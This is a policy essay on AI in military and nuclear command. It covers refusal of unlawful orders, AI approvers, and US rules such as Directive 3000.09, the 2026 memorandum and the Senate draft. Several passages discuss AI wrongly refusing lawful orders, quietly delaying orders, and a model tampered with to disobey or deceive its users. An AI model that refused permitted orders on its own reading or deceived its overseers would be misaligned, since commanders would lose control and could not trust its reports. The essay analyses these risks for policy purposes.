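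Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, hoped certification would solve two opposite problems. Officers might carry out a reckless order, or they might doubt a justified one and refuse it. Certification would give them firm legal grounds to refuse a reckless order and more confidence in a justified one. It would also make it harder for a hacker, or an aide who carries the president's briefcase, to insert a false order.

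The main objection is that requiring extra approvals could weaken deterrence. Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, argues that it would cause delay and could persuade an enemy that the United States might fail to act. This is a serious problem for a vote in Congress, where 535 members might argue over the plan or leak it. It is less serious for Betts and Waxman's proposal, which lets each official name a substitute and does not apply under enemy attack. Whitlark accepts that two officials could act faster than Congress but still thinks the delay unwise. She would instead have the officials discuss possible scenarios with Congress in peacetime.

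Knight-Boyle expects the exception for enemy attack to cause disputes over whether an attack is under way. If a false alarm convinced everyone that missiles were coming, the exception would also remove the need for a second signature just when someone most needed to question the evidence.

Critics also argue that Congress can't give an appointed official a veto over the commander in chief. Betts and Waxman reply that certification helps ensure the military carries out the president's real commands. Knight-Boyle doubts that an official the president appointed would be much of a check. She concludes that sole authority may be the best available system as long as nuclear weapons exist, though she means this as a criticism of relying on them.

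If Congress adopted Betts and Waxman's proposal, the defense secretary would mostly confirm again that the order was authentic, and the attorney general would judge whether it was legal. Nobody would have to certify that the information behind the order was true or that the strike was wise. The proposal would help with those questions by making the president explain the order to two more people, either of whom might object.

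### When must a soldier refuse?

American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, but the law presumes that an order is lawful. An officer who wrongly refuses can be imprisoned for up to five years in peacetime and sentenced to death in wartime. The duty to refuse is clearest when an order is manifestly unlawful, meaning that any reasonable person would recognize it as criminal. An order to shoot prisoners is the usual example.

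The best-known description of a genuine but wrong order comes from an Israeli court, which said a "black flag" flies over it. The case arose from events on October 29, 1956, when Israeli border police were enforcing a curfew in several Arab villages, with orders to shoot anyone found outside. Many villagers were at work and did not know about the curfew. In Kafr Qasim, the police killed about 50 people as they came home. Officers in other villages had the same orders, but most let the workers through.

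Most bad orders don't look wrong to the people who carry them out. The troops preparing to board the Chinese ship in 2026 had no obvious reason to think the operation unlawful, and a sailor who launches a cruise missile can't tell from the coordinates that the target is a school. Refusal is therefore a much weaker safeguard against mistakes than against crimes that subordinates can recognize.

### What happens when AI replaces the people who could refuse?

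Torges warns that fully obedient AI would remove this safeguard. Feaver told the Senate that taking people out of the nuclear launch sequence had been technically possible for decades, but that every generation of leaders had thought it foolhardy. He said that people add risks but also chances to catch an error.

AI systems that sometimes refuse orders would not fully replace the people in those posts. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through ten officers, and each would refuse it 30 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is about 97 percent (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If ten copies of one AI model with the same refusal rate fill those posts and all make the same decision, the chance is only 30 percent. Real officers influence each other, so 97 percent is too optimistic. One refusal also stops the order only if nobody can bypass the officer who refuses,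 and in a missile squadron other crews can.

However, people are unreliable safeguards, as the killings at Kafr Qasim showed. Soldiers also commit crimes that nobody ordered, out of fear or revenge. An AI system could in principle apply the same legal limits every time, and Modern War Institute argues that designers can build such limits into a system more consistently than one person can apply them in the moment. But the system would also repeat any mistake in those limits. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Agentic Database and Military Command* leaves open whether AI command systems could apply ethical principles reliably under stress or when an enemy is trying to confuse them.

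### Why would a commander buy an AI that can refuse?

Torges expects commanders to resist "soundness of command", meaning checks on their own orders. Knight-Boyle similarly thinks that presidents are unlikely to limit their own authority, and that a successor could easily reverse any limit a president did adopt.

AI may make it harder to stop an order that is genuine but wrong. Human soldiers can refuse such an order without their commander's approval, but an AI system's ability to refuse depends on its developers, whose customer is the organization giving the orders.

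In March 2026, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said that a rogue developer might tamper with a model so that it disobeyed or tricked its military users (Defense One, 2026). His concern is reasonable because an officer in combat can't easily tell a principled refusal from sabotage. Developers could reduce the problem by publishing the grounds for refusal in advance and letting the military test them.

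Betts and Waxman's argument suggests one reason a commander might accept such limits anyway. If human officers know that the AI will refuse criminal orders, they may trust the orders it passes on and so resist lawful ones less.

### Two rules for AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break important laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law, even if their superiors tell them to. They would otherwise carry out their instructions.

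Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives a similar reason for refusal. People who seized power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials. AI could make their cooperation unnecessary, so Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help with such seizures of power. The constitution covers the company's general-access models, so a specialized military model might follow different rules.

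The other approach is to build AI that never resists the people authorized to control it. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, comes close to this. According to THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing a task, and requires models to accept being shut down. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The main argument for this approach is that an AI system's values or judgment may be faulty, and people can correct its mistakes only if it lets them.

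The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because an AI can refuse to act without resisting control. A drone that stays on the ground and reports why does not stop anyone from switching it off or sending another drone. Anthropic's constitution also tells Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, and Microsoft's draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around its rules. The main disagreement is over whether an AI should decline an order from the proper authority because of its own reading of the law.

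### An unlawful deployment at home

Suppose a president who has lost an election sends an automated force a validly signed order to surround the legislature and detain its members before they can confirm the result.

A law-following AI should refuse, since the order is plainly criminal. Using the same model throughout the force could help. Coup plotters usually choose units they trust, but if every drone ran the same model, no unit would be more loyal to them than another. They would first have to replace the model, which takes time and the help of technicians, and requiring joint approval for software changes would make that harder.

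A clever plotter would try to make the order look lawful. The president might claim that armed rebels had taken over the legislature, or split the operation into tasks that look harmless, such as closing a bridge and guarding a door. An AI system that received only one task would have as little information about the operation's purpose as a launch officer in a bunker. It would need to see the original order as well as its own task.

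Real cases can be much less clear. In June 2025, President Trump took control of 2,000 members of the California National Guard and sent them to Los Angeles, along with 700 Marines, during protests over immigration raids. A federal judge found the Guard call-up illegal, but an appeals court allowed it to continue while the case went on. An AI that refused only manifestly unlawful orders would probably have obeyed, as the troops did.

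An AI that never resists authorized people would carry out the order against the legislature too. Any check would have to come from people, such as a second approver who refused to sign. A court could also order the force to stop, but unless the AI's designers had included courts among the authorities it obeys and had settled whose order prevails, the AI would still obey whoever holds the signing keys.

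### A lawful order that the AI misjudges

Suppose enemy soldiers have occupied an empty school and are firing mortars from it at friendly troops. The commander has seen recent video of the building and orders a lawful attack. But the AI refuses because it relies on an old database that lists the school as in use.

This is the Minab mistake in reverse, and troops under fire could die as a result. Every system that used the same model and database would refuse, so giving the order to another drone would not help. An enemy who learned the rule could also plant false records to protect its positions. An AI that wrongly refused 1 percent of lawful attacks would block about 130 in a campaign of 13,000 strikes. At 0.01 percent it would block about one, but designers might reach that rate only by limiting refusals to flagrant cases.

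An AI that never resists would rightly carry out the attack on the mortars, but it would also have carried out the strike on the school in Minab, even if it had noticed the play areas in recent images. Such an AI could at least have warned someone before the strike.

An armed force could treat the two cases differently. When the AI doubts a target, it could say, as Kehler described, that it has a question and isn't ready to proceed. A second officer with separate evidence could then quickly overrule it, and the system would record the officer's name. The AI should object openly. A human officer may sometimes quietly delay a reckless order, but if a machine did the same, commanders could not tell the delay from a fault.

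The AI should refuse more firmly when ordered to carry out any of a short list of acts, such as using force against the country's own legislature, courts or voters. Only someone outside the president's control should be able to overrule these refusals. A mistaken refusal would usually do less harm in these cases than in battle, because police and human soldiers could still respond to a real emergency. The list would have to stay short, since each addition would give the AI more chances to block a lawful order.

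### Should an AI hold one of the approvals?

The brigade described earlier required approval from two of three people for its larger drone attacks. If an AI replaced one of them, the commander and the AI could authorize an attack with no other human involved. If the AI approved nearly every request, either of the two remaining people could in effect authorize an attack alone. In the earlier example, an enemy could then authorize an attack about 2 percent of the time, compared with 0.03 percent under the original rule.

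An AI approver could also repeat errors it had helped to create, for instance by approving a target that the same model had identified. It faces no punishment for a criminal decision, whereas the threat of prison gives a human approver a reason to look carefully.

For these reasons an AI should not supply any of the approvals needed to use force, but it could still usefully object. Suppose the AI examines each request using separate data, and an objection raises the required human approvals from two to three. An enemy who secretly controlled the AI could keep it from objecting, but would still need two human approvers, as many as if there were no AI.

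Requiring all three humans to approve an order when the AI objects might block few additional legitimate orders. In the earlier example, each approver was unavailable 10 percent of the time, so at least two were available for 97.2 percent of legitimate orders. If the AI wrongly objected to 1 percent of legitimate orders, the share that could be approved would fall only to 97.0 percent (0.99 × 97.2 + 0.01 × 72.9). An enemy could reduce it further by provoking objections and killing one approver, so the third approval should not be required for urgent self-defense.

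The larger risk is that the humans would treat the AI's silence as approval and check the order less carefully. The system could reduce this risk by hiding the AI's opinion until each person has recorded a decision.

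## What do governments now require, and what do their rules leave out?

Several nuclear-armed states have promised that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the United States requires senior officials to review many weapons that can choose their own targets. But none of the main public rules requires the person approving an attack to have information from a source other than the AI that helped plan it, and none makes AI involvement a reason to require a second approver.

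To address the failures described earlier, a rule would have to require a human act, independent information on which to base it, and more than one approver. So far, governments have mostly written rules about the human act.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

The main American law on the subject is the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, a very short section of the annual defense policy act that became law in December 2024. It states as national policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and lists three things to protect: how weapons function, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons takes "positive human actions".

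Congress wrote "should not" rather than "must not", and the section sets no penalty and requires no inspections or reports. The human actions it calls for come after the president's decision, so launch officers turning their keys would satisfy it even if AI had produced the warning, ranked the options and drafted the recommendation. The requirement that two officers turn keys comes only from older nuclear rules. In the same section, Congress also welcomes AI in early warning networks and strategic planning, as long as the military takes "particular care".

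The United States, Britain and France went further in 2022, in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warnings and intelligence. However, an officer who reads an AI-written summary to the president without checking it is still involved in informing the decision.

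A 2024 framework for US national security agencies turned this promise into an instruction by prohibiting the use of AI to remove the human from those same actions. The framework accompanied a memorandum by President Biden, which President Trump replaced on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which seems to include the framework. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC described the change as removing guardrails.

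Section 1638 is a statute, so a memorandum can't repeal it. The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it calls for a classified annex, so the government may have nuclear rules that outsiders can't see.

The US–China statement of November 2024 is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information used to make that decision. Defense analysts Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call China's agreement "a valuable first step" and say much work remains.

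Russia is not a party to either statement. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control. The resolution is not binding, and most nuclear-armed states voted against it or abstained.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

The main American rule for conventional forces is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment."

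The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target, and it doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the term was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. There may be time for a person to approve each shot from a drone that patrols for hours, but not from a gun that shoots down incoming missiles.

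The directive is much more specific about who must approve a new weapon:

| Stage | Officials who must all approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Before the weapon enters service | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

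The weapon must go through both stages again if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from the operator. This resembles the expiring permissions in the brigade example, although the directive doesn't require a separate lock to enforce them. Designers must also protect the weapon against tampering and hacking.

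Nuclear weapon designers have to meet numerical limits on the risk of a premature detonation. The directive sets no comparable limits on risk or reliability, but it requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds for both.

Some weapons don't need the senior review:

- weapons that attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people
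- supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit on targets
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The first exemption depends partly on what the military intends, because it covers a weapon only if the weapon has no mode in which it is meant to choose its own targets. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Such a drone might be exempt because of how the military plans to use it, and a later change in those plans would give it far more autonomy without any new hardware.

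It is also hard to say when an operator has selected a "specific target group". In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes before launch. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks nearby. If they may, the operator has approved something closer to "any tank in this area" than to a particular formation.

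### How strong is the senior review?

The three officials approve a type of weapon rather than its use, although requiring them all to agree resembles multi-party authorization. The brigade's swarm would need their review because it chose its own targets within a valley. Once the swarm had passed the review, the directive would let one commander launch all 200 drones, unless other rules prevented it.

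The three officials may also be less independent than they look. They would presumably see many of the same test results, and all three answer to the defense secretary. If a model had a flaw that appeared only under conditions the testers had left out, the results would reassure all three officials. A second round of approval would help if new tests were run in between, but not if officials only reread the old results.

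The deputy defense secretary alone can also waive most of the review in cases of "urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. Commanders are most likely to claim such a need in wartime, when an enemy will also be looking for flaws. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* covers notification of these waivers, which lets Congress ask questions but does not give it a vote.

Outsiders can't tell how well the review works. Breaking Defense reports that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to undergo it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson, asked again after the 2023 revision, said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The small number of early reviews might mean that designers avoided risky weapons or that most projects fit an exemption.

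The directive does not bind other countries, and no treaty takes its place. Just Security notes that the United Nations wanted a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but governments still disagree about how to define them. Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator.

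### AI that helps to choose targets

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. Its senior review therefore probably doesn't cover software that ranks targets for a commander or a chatbot that helps an analyst write an intelligence report, even though both can determine what an armed force attacks.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon has used Claude in Maven to list and rank targets, a use of these models that is already common. The strictest review applies to autonomous weapons, so it largely misses this use.

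Just Security also finds it unclear how the directive would treat "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out a series of steps while advising commanders. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research organization CSIS, proposes treating the software "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) as a weapon system in its own right.

This would close the gap, but it could make the review unworkable. Maven combines many sources and models, and if every important update needed six signatures, the military might wait months to correct a known fault. A narrower rule could require senior review for new uses of the software, such as ranking human targets, and leave routine updates to testers. Neither rule would have corrected the old database entry behind the Minab strike unless reviewers had also examined the data.

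### What changed in 2026?

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy to speed up adoption throughout the military. One of its projects was to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Hegseth also told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its own limits, which led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

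"Any lawful use" is a broad standard. An attack can be lawful even if it rests on a mistake, as long as the attackers took feasible precautions and reasonably believed they had a military target. The standard also doesn't specify who decides beforehand whether a use is lawful.

Trump's memorandum of June 5 went further by requiring contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

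The memorandum largely settles the argument in the United States over whether the state or its suppliers should set the limits. The government has a good reason to set them itself, since a company that could switch off a model during a war would have a kind of veto over the armed forces. But Davidson and colleagues wanted suppliers to enforce some limits because a leader trying to seize power could not remove those limits alone. The memorandum removes much of that check and does not require several officials to approve changes to the government's own controls.

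Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memo places accountability for military AI in the chain of command, not with outside regulators. The memo also calls for AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct a system, but a system under the complete control of one corrupt general would meet that definition.

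The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. Public accounts do not make clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 requirements may have changed. Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth in June that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

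On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7 and wants the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Creating the command requires legislation. The planners wrote that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

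The command's approved mission is to help industry and the armed forces quickly build and sustain large numbers of cheap drones. The mission statement that Vincent quotes doesn't cover who may authorize their use, and the danger of concentrated control depends heavily on this. A headquarters that trains drone units and assigns them to regional commanders would leave control fairly spread out. One that could also direct the drones in battle, or send new software to all of them, would be an obvious target for a hacker or a coup plotter.

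### The Senate's draft

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense act for fiscal year 2027 with more detailed rules. According to Liang, the draft would write the directive's review into law, so a defense secretary could not abolish it with a memorandum. It would also require that human operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the weapon keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

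The draft would also forbid using AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This is firmer than the "should not" in Section 1638. The draft omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. AI could still suggest targets and describe the threat.

The most useful part of the draft may be a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Without such records, nobody can tell how often reviewers catch a bad target. The new rules would also need enough testers to work, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the main operational testing office by two-thirds.

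The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion. In the summer, Liang thought the Senate's rules might not become law.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Does it require a human act? | Independent information? | More than one approver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear two-person rule | Yes | No | Two people for critical tasks, but not for the president's decision |
| US, British and French promise, 2022 | Yes, in informing and carrying out the decision | No | No |
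| US–China statement, 2024 | Yes, in the decision | No | No |
| Section 1638 | Yes, in carrying out the decision | No | No |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Someone activates the weapon but need not approve each target | No, but people must be able to audit data sources | For a type of weapon, not for each attack |
| Trump's memorandum, 2026 | No specific act, but commanders remain accountable | No, but it favors having several suppliers | No |
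| Senate draft, 2026 | Yes for a nuclear launch, and human supervision of other weapons | No, but weapons must keep targeting records | For a type of weapon, not for each attack |

Some of these rules would make independent checks easier. Auditable data and targeting records can help investigators trace an error, and a second supplier could provide a second opinion, though it might make the same mistakes. But an officer could comply with every rule in the table while relying on a single AI-written report to approve an attack.

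Independent information is harder to regulate than the number of signatures. An inspector can easily count signatures, but has to trace two reports back to their sensors, databases and models to judge whether they are independent. Always requiring a second source would also block some justified attacks for which only one exists. A government could start by requiring approvers to record whether they had a separate source, and require one only when there was time to get it.

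### Should governments go further?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) argues that keeping a "human in the loop" is necessary but not enough. It is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or have too little time to question them. The people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

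The organization wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews. These are independent, periodic examinations of nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to reduce the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. New reviews would have to question some old assumptions, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that testers can adequately check them.

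Reviewers could address the missing requirement for independent information by taking a sample warning, tracing each statement in the president's briefing back to its source, and marking every place where AI had selected or interpreted the data. They could then run an exercise based on the false alarm of June 1980, with a polished AI assessment in place of the strange numbers, to see whether officers would still find the error.

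Periodic reviews can become outdated because AI changes quickly. In his memorandum, Trump tells agencies to provide the most advanced models "without delay". If a review takes a year and the military replaces its models every few months, the reviewers will describe a model the military no longer uses. Their findings would stay relevant longer if they reviewed the procedures and equipment around the model, for example by checking whether officers can still see the direct sensor readings.

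Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that security agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. These safeguards would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but no government will let a rival search its warning software, and a copy shown to inspectors might not be the one in use. Some modest agreements would need little verification, such as agreements to share lessons from false alarms or to describe how officers check a warning without revealing the software.

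Scharre and Depp give a reason to worry less about nuclear AI in particular. They write that it is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. Progress on the nuclear side continues, for example in cybersecurity for nuclear communications. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's warning can still be true, because the Pentagon may put little AI into the launch system while its intelligence tools shape what a president hears in a crisis.

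One can also argue that human leaders are the greater danger. No government is known to have given AI the authority to launch a nuclear weapon, while the American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. A promise to keep humans in control would not stop a reckless leader, so on this view, limits on presidential authority would reduce the risk more than new rules for software.

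Suppose, for illustration, that a leader's recklessness creates a 0.5 percent chance of nuclear war each year and false information creates a separate 0.1 percent chance. If AI tripled the chance from false information, the total would rise from about 0.6 to 0.8 percent, and recklessness would still account for most of it. But presidents have refused for decades to share their authority, while they have good reason to want accurate warnings. Better checks on information might therefore be worth pursuing first, even if they address the smaller risk.

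The argument is weaker for conventional forces. Their commanders already act on AI-produced information every day, and an outdated database or an invented cargo can lead even a careful leader to go after the wrong target.
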